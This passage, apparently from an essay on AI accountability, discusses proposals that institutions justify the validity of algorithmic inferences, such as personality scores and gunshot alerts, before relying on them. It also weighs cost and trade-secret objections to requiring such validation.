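In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a legal right to fill this gap. It would cover inferences that damage privacy or reputation, and those that are hard to verify but influence important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person concerned could then challenge an unreasonable inference.

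In 2021, an employer that wanted to reject applicants using Crystal's personality scores from their LinkedIn profiles would have struggled to meet the third requirement, because the same person's résumé and profile produced only weakly related scores. The employer would also have to explain why the trait matters for the job, which even a perfectly reliable score wouldn't establish.

The Validity Case, which Mukundan and colleagues proposed in October 2026, turns similar ideas into a procedure. An institution would write down each claim it relies on, the evidence for it, the people and settings the evidence covers, and what would make it stop using the product. The vendor would supply evidence about what the product can do, and the customer would have to show that this evidence applies in its own setting. If the consequences were severe or the assumptions disputed, an independent assessor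 would review the case.

The assessor's response would depend on what is wrong:

- If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it.
- If the claim makes sense but the evidence is too weak, the institution must get more evidence, narrow the use or not rely on the product.
- If the evidence supports a limited use, the institution may use the product only in that way.
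- If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution must suspend the affected use and reconsider past decisions.

The employer with the retention forecast, for example, would have to remove the word "diligence" from its reasons for rejection and its advice to managers. It could not reject people automatically until it had evidence that the forecast worked for all applicants and that the policy improved hiring. An applicant with a career break could ask for a review without having to prove they are diligent.

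The proposal doesn't require certainty if the same action would be right across the whole range of possibilities. For example, the precision of New York's gunshot alerts in June 2023 was between 13% and 95%. A city might reasonably send a patrol car at either figure, but an officer who treats an alert as grounds to search somebody nearby needs precision much closer to 95%.

Mukundan and colleagues derive the duty from a 2017 ruling of India's Supreme Court that recognised privacy as a fundamental right. The court didn't rule on the validity of AI inferences, so the duty is their extension of its reasoning. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether a Validity Case would improve decisions. Assessors might disagree, or companies might simply produce more paperwork.

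### Cost, trade secrets and small companies

Cost is a serious objection to requiring validation, especially for rare targets. To measure recall on 100 true cases of a condition that affects one patient in 1,000, a company would need to check about 100,000 randomly chosen patients. At $5 each, that would cost $500,000. This is $1,000 per customer for a vendor with 500 hospitals, but $100,000 per customer for a start-up with five. A strict rule could therefore protect the large companies whose products most need competition.

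Regulators can limit the burden on small companies by asking for less evidence when errors do little harm. The FTC already considers the cost of evidence, and Mukundan and colleagues reject any universal accuracy threshold. They also suggest that customers share the vendor's evidence rather than repeat all the testing, although each would still need to check local conditions. Weak rules can also hurt small companies, because a start-up that truthfully reports 85% accuracy may lose customers to a competitor that falsely claims 98%.

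Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to testing a product than to publishing its source code. Wachter and Mittelstadt recognise that companies could use trade secret law to resist explaining their inferences. But a buyer can learn a product's recall and false positive rate without seeing how it works, and NIST publishes error rates for face recognition software whose code remains secret. Mukundan and colleagues add that even full access to a model wouldn't establish what its score means.

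Secrecy is harder to reconcile with a right to challenge an individual decision. A rejected applicant may need to know which records the software used, but a vendor could fear that revealing them would help competitors or let applicants manipulate their scores. One compromise would be to show the records to an independent reviewer who can overturn the decision. The applicant would then have to trust the reviewer instead of the vendor.
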